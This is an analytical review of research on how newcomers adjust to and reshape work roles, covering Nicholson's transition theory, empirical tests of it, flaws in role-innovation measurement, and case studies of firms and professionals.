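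Schein's scheme puts a woman who has hardly changed in the same custodial column as one who has learned a new occupation, though an employer would need to train and support them quite differently. Nicholson's scheme misses a different distinction, which appears in the bottom two rows. If a bakery owner hears only that his manager has "developed the role", he can't tell whether he still owns an ordinary bakery or is now paying for a school.

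We also can't tell from the amount of discretion which kind of innovation to expect. The owner might let the manager choose every recipe and supplier but insist that the shop make as much money as it can. She would then have a lot of discretion over means but none over ends. The theory plausibly predicts that she will change the role a lot, but nearly all of the change will be content innovation. To predict role innovation in Schein's sense, we would have to measure discretion over goals separately. A safety researcher who chooses her own experiments but has no say over releases is in much the same position.

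### Power, resistance and time

Someone has to grant discretion, and can usually take it back, but Nicholson's theory treats it as a feature of the job. Woods (1998), in *Reconstructing Nursing*, studied nurses in Britain's National Health Service who were becoming "advanced nurse practitioners", then the highest level of clinical practice. The profession's governing body supported the new roles and universities had designed courses for them, but the result for each of the five nurses at the centre of the research depended on influential people in that nurse's own institution.

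In an article on the same transition, Woods describes three stages. The nurses began as idealists. They then discovered that other people controlled the goal of their role and how they carried it out. They took more than a year to settle into acquiescence and compromise. In their first month, these nurses could easily have told a researcher that they had a lot of discretion, and they would have been wrong. So it matters for the theory whether discretion means the freedom people believe they have or the freedom they find when they try to use it. Other people's control over the goal also matters, because a nurse can often try a new method without asking but can't set a new goal for the role by herself.

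Colleagues can resist a change even when the person in charge approves of it. Wang reports an argument from Shay and Baack's research that hotel managers posted abroad may struggle to get new behaviour from local staff, because the staff are not newcomers and already know how the company expects them to behave. The independent bakery could have the same problem. Its owner has given the manager complete freedom, but the head baker has made the dough his own way for thirty years and does not intend to stop. Nicholson's theory accounts for what the manager wants but not for what the baker wants. The baker may also have good reasons, since he has seen several managers come and go and remembers that it went badly when one of them changed the flour.

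The theory is about adjustment, so it doesn't cover what happens to a changed role later. In Nicholson's later model, the transition cycle, people eventually settle into a job, but *Transition Cycle*, a short guide to the model, notes that someone who changes jobs in quick succession may never settle. Wang also cites Ashforth and Saks's suggestion that researchers consider how long people expect to stay in a role. Someone who expects to leave in eighteen months may not bother to change much, or may rush to change everything and leave before her colleagues have got used to the changes.

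A role consists of what other people expect, so role development can be large and still disappear when the person responsible for it leaves. Suppose the manager gives the independent bakery a new menu and new hours, then takes a job in another city. The owner might tell the next manager to keep them, or the staff might go back to the old menu within a week. In both cases, a questionnaire the first manager filled in after her first year would show high role development.

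## How well has Nicholson's theory held up when tested?

Researchers tested Nicholson's theory directly at least six times between 1987 and 1995. Four studies by Michael West, alone or with colleagues, mostly supported it. Two studies by other researchers gave it less support, and one of them found that discretion and novelty made little difference to how people adjusted.

A good test would measure how much discretion and novelty a job offers and how much control and feedback its new holder wants, then track how much the person and the job change. Researchers can't assign managers to jobs at random, so they have followed people who were moving to new jobs anyway and given them questionnaires. These studies can show that people with more discretion report changing their jobs more, but they can't easily show that discretion caused the changes.

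### Discretion and novelty

West found the clearest evidence that discretion matters when he followed about 1,700 British managers through job changes. Managers with more discretion reported more role innovation, which he defined broadly as any significant new behaviour. So did managers who wanted to grow in their work and those who had innovated more before they moved.

The effect of earlier innovation is hard to interpret. If the bakery manager rearranged her old branch, we would expect her to rearrange the next one too. Her old job may have taught her the habit, she may always have had it, or she may look for employers who allow it. Only the first is what Nicholson meant by the influence of earlier jobs. West concluded that the theory needed to include more social and motivational causes.

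He also found that managers who changed their roles tended to report personal change and greater satisfaction. The theory allows a person and a job to change together. But if they usually change together, exploration and replication should be common, and absorption and determination should be rarer than a table with four equal boxes suggests.

For *Transitions into newly created jobs*, West, Nicholson and Rees surveyed 2,304 managers and followed 1,100 of them over time. Moves into newly created jobs were so common that a theory limited to jobs with a predecessor would be of limited use. The researchers compared managers' satisfaction and personal change after such moves with many possible causes, including the job's characteristics, the organisation's culture, where managers got their information about the role, and how anxious they had been beforehand. The results generally supported Nicholson's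 predictions, though the researchers thought some of his concepts needed refining. They also found that theories in which people actively grow into a new job fitted radical moves better than theories in which people merely cope with stress.

In *Innovations and personal change* (1995), Munton and West questioned 121 British employees at three points while they relocated for work. They used a statistical model that allows two variables to affect each other, which suits a theory in which people and jobs change together. The results were generally consistent with Nicholson's theory. However, self-esteem also influenced how people adjusted, beyond the effect of job characteristics, and the theory doesn't currently include it.

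Relocation slightly complicates the test, however. Someone who moves to a new city may have to find a house, a school and a doctor in the same month that she starts work, so if she says that she has changed a lot, the job may be only part of the reason. A sample of 121 is also small for this kind of model.

Black and Ashford's *Fitting In or Making Jobs Fit* (1995) tested the theory on new hires and found much less support for it. Job novelty and job discretion had little effect on whether people changed themselves or their jobs. Some induction tactics did have an effect. Whether an employer affirmed newcomers' identities or tried to change them affected how much newcomers changed themselves, and whether it used fixed or variable timetables affected how much they changed their jobs. Black and Ashford concluded that the causes in the theory might only moderately predict how new hires adjust.

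New hires' jobs may be too alike to show the effects of novelty and discretion. If nearly every job in a sample is new to the person doing it, a researcher can't learn much about the effect of novelty, even if novelty matters a lot over a whole career. The same is true of discretion if nearly everyone has a boss who watches closely. West's managers probably had a wider range of jobs.

Ashforth and Saks also tested the theory in *Work-role transitions* (1995). They surveyed 295 business school graduates after four months in new jobs and 223 after ten months, and found mixed support.

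Who did the research may also matter. Nicholson co-wrote one of the four favourable studies, and West worked on all four. Researchers who like a theory may choose settings and questions that suit it, even without doing anything wrong, so independent tests are especially valuable. But both independent tests studied new hires or recent graduates, while West mostly studied people further into their careers, so we can't tell whether the results are explained by who did the research or by the participants' career stage.

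### What newcomers want from the job

West and Rushton collected questionnaires and diaries from 145 student nurses at various stages of training to study what happens when people with a strong desire for control have jobs with little discretion. The students who most wanted control were more likely than the others to innovate in their roles. They also changed more as people and reported more surprise and frustration.

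The desire for control therefore seems to have had some effect even where the job allowed little discretion. But West and Rushton describe much of this as attempted innovation. They suggest that the lack of discretion hindered students' attempts, and that students became frustrated and thought about leaving as a result. If a student proposes a better way to hand over patients at the end of a shift and the ward sister tells her to do it the usual way, she has innovated only in the sense that she tried to change how the work is done.

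The study shows that people in the same restricted job can respond to it quite differently. It can't show how much discretion matters in general, because it had no comparison group of nurses with plenty of discretion.

Black and Ashford got a different result for the desire for control. Nicholson expected it to affect mainly how much people change their jobs, but in this sample it affected how much they changed themselves and not how much they changed their jobs. The desire for feedback had the same effect, as Nicholson predicted.

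Both studies therefore link the desire for control to personal change, which the theory did not predict. This may be because learning a job thoroughly, which is a form of personal change, is also a way to gain control. A bakery manager who becomes a food-safety inspector can't alter the checklist, but if she learns it better than her supervisor has, he may stop checking her work, which would give her more freedom.

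*Autonomy's impact on newcomer proactive behaviour and socialization* (2015) directly examined the fit between the autonomy newcomers want and the autonomy they have. It surveyed newcomers twice and compared two accounts of how this fit affects what they do. The results favoured a self-regulatory account, in which newcomers adjust their own behaviour in response to the fit. This supports the idea that discretion and the desire for it need to be studied together, since the same amount of freedom may be too little for one person and too much for another, though the study did not test Nicholson's theory itself.

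### The predictions against the results

| Prediction | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion increases role development | Mixed | West found that it did among managers; Black and Ashford found little effect among new hires |
| Novelty increases personal development | Mixed | Munton and West had results generally consistent with the theory; Black and Ashford found little effect |
| Desire for control increases role development | Mixed | West and Rushton found more innovation, much of it perhaps only attempted; Black and Ashford found no significant effect |
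| Desire for control affects the job more than the person | Unsupported | West and Rushton and Black and Ashford both linked it to personal change |
| Desire for feedback affects personal development | Supported, in one test | Black and Ashford |
| Earlier jobs affect role development | Supported, but open to other explanations | West found that managers who had innovated before tended to do so again |
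| Induction affects both outcomes | Supported, though different tactics mattered for each | Black and Ashford |

The table makes the theory look a little worse than it is, because most of the unfavorable results come from a single study. If Black and Ashford's sample was unusual, the predictions about discretion and novelty might hold up quite well. The table also shows how little evidence there is on some of the predictions. Only one study in it bears on feedback, for example, and a second could easily disagree.

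Discretion seems to help people change their jobs, at least among managers. I would not rely on the theory to predict which of its four modes a particular newcomer will end up in.

### Research since 2015

Recent researchers seem to have used the theory more than they have tested it. Wang used it to sort Taiwanese expatriates in Britain into two groups, "visitors" and "explorers". Visitors typically came for a fixed period without their families, often to work in banking or transport, in subsidiaries with many other expatriates. Explorers tended to bring their families and have open-ended postings in sectors such as IT, with fewer expatriates around them. These differences could plausibly affect how people adjust, and most are not in Nicholson's theory. But Wang's interviews can't show whether the theory is right, because Wang used the theory to sort the people interviewed.

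*Professional Role Transition in Nursing* also uses the theory as a framework, but it wrongly groups replication with absorption as modes that focus on personal development. In replication, neither the person nor the job changes much. Mistakes like this make it harder to combine results from different studies.

Other studies have looked at causes that Nicholson left out. *Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* (2019) reports on 102 recent graduates of a university in south China. Graduates whose supervisors expected them to be creative were more inclined to change their roles. The standardized coefficient was 0.34, so graduates one standard deviation higher on supervisor expectations scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on innovation. The researchers attributed this link to engagement, the energy and dedication people bring to their work. When they controlled for engagement,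 the coefficient fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant.

Engagement went with much more innovation among graduates who felt like outsiders in the organisation (a slope of 0.62), but among those who felt like insiders the slope was only 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that insiders have more to lose if their colleagues dislike a change. They advise employers who want innovation to make use of a newcomer's first couple of months, before she feels that she belongs.

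That advice goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured engagement, belonging and innovation at the same time, so the graduates might have felt like outsiders because they kept trying to change things. It also isn't obvious that colleagues will listen to an outsider. Chen and Cooper-Thomas, in *When do supervisor expectations for creativity lead to newcomer innovative role orientation*, followed 161 graduates of a university in south-west England. Supervisors' expectations for creativity were more strongly related to innovation when the graduates thought their peers supported new ideas. The two findings are compatible, because a newcomer can feel she doesn't quite belong and still have colleagues who like her suggestions.

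Nicholson's theory could fit both studies if its definition of discretion included what supervisors and peers will welcome as well as what they will permit. A manager may be formally free to redesign her job but still know from her colleagues' silence in meetings that nobody wants her to.

### What the role orientation scale adds together

The Chinese study measured innovation with a five-item scale that Gareth Jones published in 1986, in the same article that regrouped Van Maanen and Schein's tactics. People rate how strongly they agree with each item, and the researcher combines the answers into one score that runs from custodial (low) to innovative (high).

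Some of the scale's items are about methods, such as whether the respondent has "altered the procedures" for doing the job. Another, which is reverse-scored, reads "The procedures for performing my job are generally appropriate in my view." But the scale also has an item about whether the respondent has changed the mission or purpose of the role. Schein would have called a change in methods content innovation and a change in mission or purpose role innovation, and the total score combines them.

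Take two hospital pharmacists. One has introduced bar-code scanning and never questioned what her job is for. The other has persuaded the hospital to judge her by how well doctors prescribe, but so far dispenses exactly as she did before. On a scale from 1 to 5, they might answer like this:

| | "I have altered the procedures" | Has changed the role's mission or purpose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
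| Pharmacist who introduced scanning | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Pharmacist with a new purpose | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A researcher who saw only the averages would think that they had done the same thing.

The wording of the items also favours the first pharmacist. The full item about altered procedures begins "While I am satisfied with my overall job responsibilities", so it describes content innovation almost exactly. Someone who altered the procedures because she was dissatisfied with her responsibilities can't easily agree with it.

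The item about appropriate procedures has a similar problem. An AI safety researcher might think her team's methods for testing models are excellent and object only to what the company does with the results. If she answers honestly, she will agree that the procedures are appropriate, which will lower her innovation score. The item also measures an opinion about the job, and plenty of people who think their procedures are terrible don't change any of them.

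*Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* dropped that item because the answers to it didn't fit well with the answers to the others. The remaining four were consistent enough by the usual standard, a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely the answers to different items go together) above 0.7. But consistency doesn't show that the items measure the same thing. Height and weight also tend to go together, even though they are different things.

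The same article describes innovation as a range, from less radical changes in procedure to major changes in the aims of a role. This treats a change in aims as a bigger version of a change in procedure, which isn't necessarily the case.

Combining the items into a single score matters less in a test of Nicholson's theory, which counts changes to objectives and methods alike, than in a test of Schein's. A researcher who wants to know how often newcomers change the purpose of a job needs a separate score for those changes. West recommended typologies of role innovation in 1987, but the Chinese study still used a single score 32 years later.

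Not all researchers have used Jones's scale. West published his own in *A measure of role innovation at work* (1987). West finds that discretion matters and others find that it doesn't, which may be partly because they count different things as innovation.

### Trying to change a job and succeeding

People can also truthfully say they innovate when all their attempts have failed. Ashforth and Saks addressed this in their 1996 study by separating attempted from actual role innovation.

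The distinction matters for Nicholson's theory because wanting control should make people try to change their jobs, whereas discretion should help them succeed. A researcher who asks only about attempts may therefore see no effect of discretion. If she asks only about successes, she may be unable to tell the most determined student nurse on a restrictive ward from one who never had an idea for changing the job.

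Ashforth and Saks found that institutionalized socialization went with less attempted and less actual role innovation. Newcomers may have tried less because they saw less that needed changing, or because they had learned that it wasn't worth trying. If only actual innovation had been lower, we might guess that employers were blocking changes that newcomers wanted. Neither result shows that newcomers accepted everything about their jobs.

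Allen and Meyer, in *Organizational Socialization Tactics* (1990), repeated and extended Jones's study and found a negative relationship between newcomers' socialization experiences and role innovation. This is probably the best established result in the area. It doesn't prove that induction is the cause, because cautious people may choose employers with structured programmes, and employers with fixed ways of doing things may be more likely to run them.

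Structured induction also had benefits. Graduates who reported more of it were less stressed, clearer about what others expected of them, more satisfied, more committed to their employers and less inclined to quit. But graduates with more individualized socialization rated their own performance higher. An employer that abolished its induction course to encourage innovation might make its new staff more stressed.

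Ashforth and Saks's two articles used the same kind of graduates and the same timing, and probably the same survey. They are useful for different reasons, but treating them as independent evidence would be a mistake.

### Who answers the questions, and how soon

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by newcomers. The same person says how much freedom she has, how much she wants, and how much she has changed the job. Someone in a good mood may give high answers to all three, and the relationship the researcher then finds between discretion and innovation will be partly due to mood. Asking the questions at different times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

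Newcomers are also badly placed to judge some of what researchers ask them. A graduate in her fourth month may be proud of introducing a weekly report when her predecessor wrote one that everyone has forgotten. She may think she has given the job a new purpose when her manager had that purpose in mind all along. Since a role consists of other people's expectations, her colleagues are better witnesses to whether it has changed. The diaries that West and Rushton collected should have reduced errors of memory, but they still recorded the students' own view of events.

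The samples are also a problem, because each covers only part of the range that the theory describes. Managers usually have more discretion than other employees, student nurses have little, and recent graduates find most things about work unfamiliar. Graduates are also a poor group for studying the influence of earlier careers, because most of them haven't had one. The Chinese graduates were 23.7 years old on average and had been in their jobs for 97 days. An experienced researcher who joins an AI company after ten years elsewhere may have firmer views about her work, more confidence in them, and a reputation that makes people listen.

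Some of the people who matter most also drop out before the final survey. Ashforth and Saks's 1995 sample fell by about a quarter between the two surveys. In the Chinese study, 178 graduates gave usable answers the first time, and the final analysis included 102. The researchers found no significant differences in age, gender or the main measures between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but they could compare only the first answers. Someone who tried to change her job in the fifth month, failed and resigned might well have ignored the next questionnaire.

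Ten months is also a short time to change what other people expect. The nurse practitioners Woods studied had not yet settled into their compromise by then. To find out whether a change lasted, a researcher would have to return after the newcomer had left and ask her successor what the job was for.

For *Making Things Happen* (2007), Frese, Garst and Fay surveyed 268 people in East Germany four times during its economic transition. They studied personal initiative, which means starting things without waiting for instructions. The characteristics of people's work affected how much control they thought they could have and how much they wanted, which in turn affected how much initiative they showed. In the long term, people who showed more initiative also changed the characteristics of their work.

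This research raises a problem for testing Nicholson's theory, although it was not itself a test. Researchers have mostly treated discretion as something the job supplies and the newcomer then uses. But if initiative changes the work, a manager with a lot of discretion in her fifth year may have it because of what she did with a little in her first.

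## Do organisations that want innovation get challenges to purpose?

Surveys that combine new methods and new purposes in one score can't show which an employer gets when it encourages new ideas, but case studies that describe what people changed can. The few relevant case studies suggest that a firm can want new ideas, and get plenty, without getting many about its aims. However, none of the researchers set out to count challenges to purpose.

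### A computer firm that hired for individuality

Epstein tested Van Maanen and Schein's predictions in the main engineering group of a computer firm, which she called LINC. The firm was about thirty years old and had grown by more than 20 per cent a year since 1976. She considered LINC innovative because its staff described it that way and because an earlier researcher had found that the firm was a recognised leader in its field. She reasoned that if the theory was right, LINC should bring people in by the tactics that lead to innovation.

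She interviewed 13 supervisors, for about an hour each, on how they recruited people and settled them in.

| Tactic expected at LINC | What the supervisors described | Epstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | An unstructured place where newcomers sink or swim | Confirmed |
| Individual | Training arranged for each person, often with a senior engineer as guide | Confirmed |
| Fixed | No set timetable for promotion | Not confirmed |
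| Contest | Promotion for performance, with no fast track | Confirmed |
| Random | Little shared idea of the stages of a career | Confirmed |
| Disjunctive | Few predecessors to copy, because the firm was growing so fast | Confirmed |
| Investiture | Recruits chosen for their individuality and then left alone | Confirmed |

Epstein thought the missing timetables did no harm because everyone at LINC was equally uncertain about promotion and engineers could tell whether their work was good. The result fits Gareth Jones's regrouping of the tactics, which Perrot, Bauer and Roussel (2012) set out, but LINC's use of investiture does not.

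Six confirmed links out of seven is also weaker evidence than it seems. Epstein didn't interview any newcomers or measure anyone's innovation. She counted a link as confirmed if LINC used the tactic she expected of an innovative organisation, so her test relies on LINC's reputation for innovation. For the informal and individual tactics, where the theory allows either outcome, she expected innovation because she already thought LINC's supervisors were innovative. The disjunctive result is doubtful too, because she allows that the senior engineers who guided newcomers might count as role models.

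She concluded that the engineers' individuality came from the way LINC selected them, and that the tactics mostly left it unchanged. An employer who copied LINC's hands-off induction but hired cautious people might end up with employees who were still cautious and also untrained.

### What LINC's engineers could change

Three supervisors told Epstein that the work that got done mattered, not how or when people did it. That is close to a definition of freedom over means. Engineers could keep their own hours, choose their own methods and push their own ideas, but somebody still had to decide which results LINC would judge them by.

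Suppose a new engineer finds a quicker way to test circuit boards. Her predecessor now looks slow, but he had the same aim, so this is content innovation. If she instead decides that the firm should build machines customers can repair themselves, even if those machines run more slowly, some of her predecessor's best work starts to look like a mistake. Epstein reports nothing like the second case, but she also reports hardly any specific innovations of the first kind, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody questioned what the firm was building.

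The engineers did have some say over what they worked on. Of the eleven supervisors who discussed how they assigned jobs, seven said they involved the employee. But one also said that the group's needs came first, and that someone might have to work in an area he had not sought. A choice between projects is valuable, but it is much less than a say in why the firm has those projects.

LINC also made it easy to change jobs within the company. Supervisors assumed that a struggling engineer was in the wrong job and could find a better one elsewhere, and one advised anybody who disliked their job or manager to transfer. The policy was humane and probably kept good people. It may also have protected projects from their critics, because an engineer who thought her project was pointless could leave it within months, and the project would go on without the person most likely to object.

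### Sameness among individualists

Eleven of the thirteen supervisors talked about "fit". They wanted creative, independent people, but also people whose personalities suited those already there. One said you could always tell a LINC person on an airplane. Five or six offered Epstein a job during the interviews, and when she pressed one of them, he said he meant it. She had programmed for years, and by then she had picked up the group's vocabulary. The offers suggest that fitting in at LINC depended at least partly on sounding like everybody else.

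Inventiveness can be a norm like any other. People who conform to it may do quite different things, which makes their conformity hard to notice. The misfit at LINC would probably have been an engineer who liked clear instructions and wanted to know when her next promotion was due. A colleague who kept inventing things because everyone expected it of her would, in a way, have been conforming, even though nobody had told her what to invent.

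Epstein suggests in a note that LINC selected recruits who already agreed with its pivotal norms and then did not force its other norms on them. If she is right, LINC secured agreement on the essentials at the recruiting interview and didn't need induction to do it. An AI company that hires researchers with original ideas, but only those who already accept its plans, could run a very loose induction and still hear few objections to those plans.

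Her evidence that LINC's people were alike is rather weak, though. She asked the supervisors open questions, let them choose what to discuss, and took the absence of contrary remarks as agreement. They were all managers and may have learned the same official account. People with similar temperaments can also disagree about purposes, and stubborn, inventive engineers might well be harder to keep committed to a single aim than placid ones.

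Van Maanen's *Doing new things in old ways* (1983) concerns organisations that, like LINC, keep recruits' existing habits instead of remaking them. Recruits bring whatever they learned elsewhere, so their colleagues may see old habits as new. Recruits can also bring a purpose, as with the pharmacist who holds up doubtful prescriptions because she was trained to. But selecting for fit makes an employer less likely to hire anyone whose idea of the job differs from its own.

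### A newcomer who declined to invent anything

Revsbæk (2014), in *Adjusting to the Emergent*, studied a Danish manufacturer with more than 10,000 employees. She followed six newcomers as they started specialist jobs such as personnel and supply chain management. She interviewed each newcomer, a longer-serving colleague and the manager who had hired them, so, unlike Epstein, she could compare their accounts of the same work.

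The company had grown fast, and its staff were used to inventing their own procedures, such as keeping home-made schedules and unofficial spreadsheets alongside the official systems. About 18 months before the study, senior executives had begun a campaign for "alignment", by which they meant common structures and ways of working. Revsbæk found that newcomers took up this theme when they talked about their new jobs. At an induction seminar, several complained that the place was unstructured and that people ignored the written procedures.

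One newcomer joined a colleague on a project to improve the logistics of the company's suppliers. He found a template on the company's internal website that someone else had made and suggested using it. The colleague was surprised that it existed and counted it as the newcomer's contribution, but pointed out that the newcomer hadn't invented it. Everyone at the firm started from scratch, so reusing something was a new way to work, and it was exactly what the executives had been asking for.

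Revsbæk calls this "socialized innovation". The newcomer broke with his colleagues' habits by adopting the company's declared ambitions, and she argues that newcomers generally adjust more to what an organisation is trying to become than to what it is. In Schein's terms, the template was a content innovation, because the project's purpose stayed the same. The newcomer may still have been using his own judgment rather than merely obeying. He had worked elsewhere and could compare, and the executives may have been right that the company needed more order.

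Another newcomer's manager said he wanted her "fresh eyes" on the department. She was assisting one very busy project manager and asked to work with others as well. Her manager refused because he gave priority to changes that would help the department's current projects. Even a change to how her own work was organised, which didn't question the purpose of anything, was outside what he had in mind when he asked for ideas.

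Revsbæk reviews an older study by Sprogøe and Elkjaer that shows a similar pattern. Managers at a retail bank and a consultancy said they wanted to learn from newcomers, but ran induction programmes that left little room for it. Newcomers still changed some things, such as how the bank's staff counted money and which media they used to reach customers. These changes could be useful, but they wouldn't lead anyone to question the bank's purpose.

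Revsbæk's method may have missed more fundamental challenges. She relied on colleagues and managers to say what a newcomer had contributed, and noticed that they tended to name things that matched their own view of what the department needed. A manager who thinks a newcomer's doubts are a nuisance is unlikely to list them as a contribution. The company also announced layoffs soon after the newcomers arrived, which gave the newcomers a good reason to keep any doubts to themselves.

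### Can a structured induction teach people to innovate?

LINC left its recruits alone, but a firm could try to train people to be inventive. Ashforth, Sluss and Saks (2007), in *Socialization tactics, proactive behavior, and newcomer learning*, treat tactics as part of the process of socialization and what newcomers learn as its content. They followed 150 business and engineering graduates through their first seven months of work and found that structured induction was associated with learning. The tactics don't determine what newcomers learn, since a formal course can teach people either to follow existing procedures or to change them.

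A hospital pharmacy could put all its recruits through the same month of classes and require each to find a fault in the dispensing procedure and propose a fix. According to Van Maanen and Schein, a formal group course should produce custodians, but these recruits would come out looking for faults. They would also have learned that dispensing is the thing to improve. The pharmacy could teach them to question whether pharmacists should spend their time dispensing at all, but few employers would design that class unless they already had another use for their time in mind.

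Hart (2000), in *Three Competing Models of Communication During Organizational Socialization*, fairly criticises researchers for obscuring the content of the messages that accompany socialisation tactics. This may help explain why Ashforth and Saks found that structured induction was associated with less innovation. If most employers use induction courses to teach existing procedures, surveys will make courses in general appear to discourage new ideas, when the cause is what those employers chose to teach.

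*Innovation in Services* (Lyons and Chatman, 2007) lists socialization and role modelling among the ways in which service firms build norms of "fresh thinking and swift execution". Van Maanen and Schein expected role models to hold innovation back, but a newcomer who copies someone who keeps looking for new ideas will learn to do the same. A junior banker who suggests a better way to finance a takeover satisfies both norms. Asking whether the bank should be helping with takeovers is also fresh thinking, but it conflicts with swift execution because it delays the deal. Lyons was Goldman Sachs's chief learning officer, so he knew such firms from the inside but also had some reason to think well of their methods.

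### Evidence on the other side

It seems likely that people can be inventive about how they pursue an organisation's purpose while accepting the purpose itself, and that a firm can encourage both. These cases make that plausible but don't show that it is common, and some of their details count against it.

One of LINC's supervisors told Epstein that engineers were "not expected to take the direction of management at face value". He may have meant only that they should work out the details for themselves, or that they should argue with their managers about where the firm was going. Another researcher, Dyer, had found that people at the same firm assumed that truth emerges through conflict. Epstein set this finding aside as irrelevant to her analysis, but it bears directly on whether anyone challenged the firm's aims, since engineers who argued about everything else would probably have argued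 about what to build.

Official induction can also be less uniform than it looks. Revsbæk describes Daskalaki's five-year study of ten organisations, in which she listened to trainers and newcomers during breaks as well as in class. Managers thought induction passed on a single culture, but in conversation people gave conflicting accounts of the organisation, and Daskalaki writes of "rebellious trainers". Although such talk doesn't change what a job is for, it shows that newcomers can hear doubts about the official purpose from the trainers chosen to teach it.

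The best counterexample is in Revsbæk's own study. A fairly new manager in the personnel department wanted her staff to help other managers think through their annual talks with employees. Until then, the staff had mostly explained how to fill in the forms. A newcomer who had worked with her before took up the new approach. A longer-serving colleague felt "old school" beside them and resigned because the job was moving too far from the work she wanted to do. If the colleague's good work no longer counted as good, this was at least close to role innovation, and newcomers brought it about, though one of them ran the department. Another manager at the same company created a new job and hired someone to fill it, but the company then laid the manager off, and the new employee left after six months.

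Newcomers may also look more conformist than they are because Revsbæk's second interviews took place only about four months after they arrived. Van Maanen and Schein thought that newcomers have most influence well after that, once their colleagues trust them, though by then they have lost some of the detachment that helps them see what should change. An engineer at LINC might have needed two years to earn the right to question her project, and she might have transferred to another one by then.

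## How have insiders changed what their jobs were for?

Researchers have followed people in universities, hospitals, and accounting and law firms who tried to change what others expected of them. Only the academics clearly gave a job a new purpose. Most of the others wanted different hours, methods or manners, but they too had to get colleagues to expect something new, so their experience helps explain how people change a role and what they lose by doing so.

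### Practitioners who became academics

For *Organizational misfits and positive identity construction*, Lam (2018) interviewed 40 people who had built careers outside universities and then taken academic jobs in the arts, humanities and social sciences at British research universities. Most had been academics for 5 to 15 years, and Lam interviewed some of them again a few years later.

Many people who moved into academia from other careers had a bad start. They lost the status they had earned, and some felt that colleagues treated them like children because they couldn't put their ideas into academic language. Those who wanted to become proper academics learned how the work was done, but often still didn't feel like academics. One man still thought of himself as marginal after more than ten years because he was not a theoretician.

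Some of the insiders' changes were only to their methods. Many avoided jargon, for example, so that practitioners could read their work. Two campaigns went further. In media arts, a group formed a Practice Committee and argued for several years that practical work could be a form of knowledge. They eventually won a doctoral programme in which students submit audio-visual work along with their writing, and other universities took up the idea. At one university, a few social scientists who felt out of place on the usual career path asked for a title that reflected their experience. Two departments made them "professors of practice" as a special arrangement, and the university later accepted this kind of career more widely.

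The reformers got universities to accept a second purpose for academic work and create posts to serve it. The original purpose remained, so a professor who writes influential theory still counts as excellent. Adding a purpose is probably easier than replacing one, since nobody has to admit to having spent a career on the wrong thing. But it works only when an organization can serve both purposes at once, as a university does when it employs both theorists and film-makers. A company deciding whether to launch a product in June or hold it back until December has to choose one.

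Many of those who became academics late in their careers made less effort to fit in. They mostly taught and kept thinking of themselves as practitioners, and some added to their jobs the work of bringing academics and practitioners together. Like the Danish newcomer who suggested using a template, these late entrants did something that was new to their colleagues but suited their employers' declared aims, because universities already wanted more "knowledge transfer".

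Lam's findings are preliminary. She also found her interviewees by searching departments' webpages, which limited her to people who still had academic jobs. She would have missed someone who campaigned for a new kind of doctorate, lost, and went back to making films.

### Private and public changes

People can change what they do without changing what anyone expects of them. *Role Distancing and the Persistance of Long Work Hours* (Lupu, Ruiz-Castro and Leca, 2020) calls this private role redefinition, and calls it public when people also try to change what others expect. The researchers interviewed 54 people at a London audit firm and 24 at a London law firm. Staff at these firms usually worked more than 50 hours a week and sometimes as many as 100.

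Colleagues at these firms thought a good professional had to work long hours, so anyone who wanted to work less was challenging a central part of the role, even though shorter hours don't change what an audit is for.

One audit director changed his working hours privately. Twice a week he took his son to nursery and came in at ten, and once a week he left at half past four. Another director did so publicly, by formally applying to work from seven until four. A third, whom the researchers call Emily, had come from banking, where she had seen a better work-life balance. She was contracted to work three days a week and refused to work on her days off. Half her team then refused to keep working with her, and she left the firm.

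About 33 per cent of the men and 54 per cent of the women tried to redefine their role. Among those who tried, 86 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men did so publicly. The sample had similar numbers of men and women, so the percentages imply that about twenty people made public attempts. Half of them left within two years of the interview. Lupu and colleagues found no change in either firm as a whole.

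The percentage is weak evidence that asking publicly for shorter hours leads people to lose their jobs. It is based on only about ten departures, and the researchers give no comparable figure for everyone else. Some people may also have asked publicly because they already cared less about staying. Emily's case is better evidence because it includes the steps between her request and her departure.

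Redefining a role privately is safer but leaves the role itself unchanged. The director who comes in at ten has a better life, but his successor will probably still be expected at nine. Someone who wants to change the purpose of a role can begin privately, but she eventually has to tell people.

### When the workplace won't change

Follmer, Talbot and colleagues (2017), in *Resolution, Relief, and Resignation*, studied what people do when they feel they don't fit in at work. They interviewed 36 employees of five British organisations, then 45 graduates of two American colleges who felt out of place after a recent change at work. They interviewed 26 of the graduates again two months later.

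People who didn't fit in responded in three main ways. Some tried to resolve the problem by leaving, changing themselves or changing their surroundings. Some looked for relief, for instance by concentrating on colleagues they liked. When neither worked, people resigned themselves to not fitting in, and either withdrew from the job or took pride in being different.

Some people who tried to change their surroundings succeeded. A newly promoted manager handed over some of the administrative tasks he was bad at. A consultant with an aggressive new boss went to him with someone from human resources and persuaded him to behave differently. These changes made the jobs more bearable but didn't give them a new purpose.

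Other attempts made things worse. One programme manager tried to share what he was learning on an MBA course, and felt that the more he tried, the more his colleagues beat him down. He got on better with them when he just agreed. Two months later he had given up and was waiting for the right job elsewhere. An executive told her employer about many concerns, saw nothing change, and stopped speaking up. Follmer and colleagues propose that such failed attempts make people more frustrated, more aware that they don't fit, and more inclined to leave.

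A new colleague would have thought the silent executive had no objections, though her employer could have learned a lot from her.

A senior accountant in the study came closest to objecting to what his job was for. His employer asked him for financial analyses he didn't believe were accurate. He had already changed how he communicated to fit in, but he wouldn't change his values, and he was rather proud of not being a "yes man". Such pride probably helps people refuse, but like rebellion, it doesn't give the job a new purpose. Most of those who took pride in not fitting in wanted to leave as soon as they could.

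### Insiders with one foot outside

*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) describes "tempered radicals", people who manage to stay in their organisation and are committed both to it and to a cause, community or ideology that may be at odds with its culture. The article drew on interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. Meyerson (2004) says the research began with 30 interviews and that she later interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 others who considered themselves change agents. The tempered radicals fought small battles, sometimes so quietly that nobody saw them as rebels.

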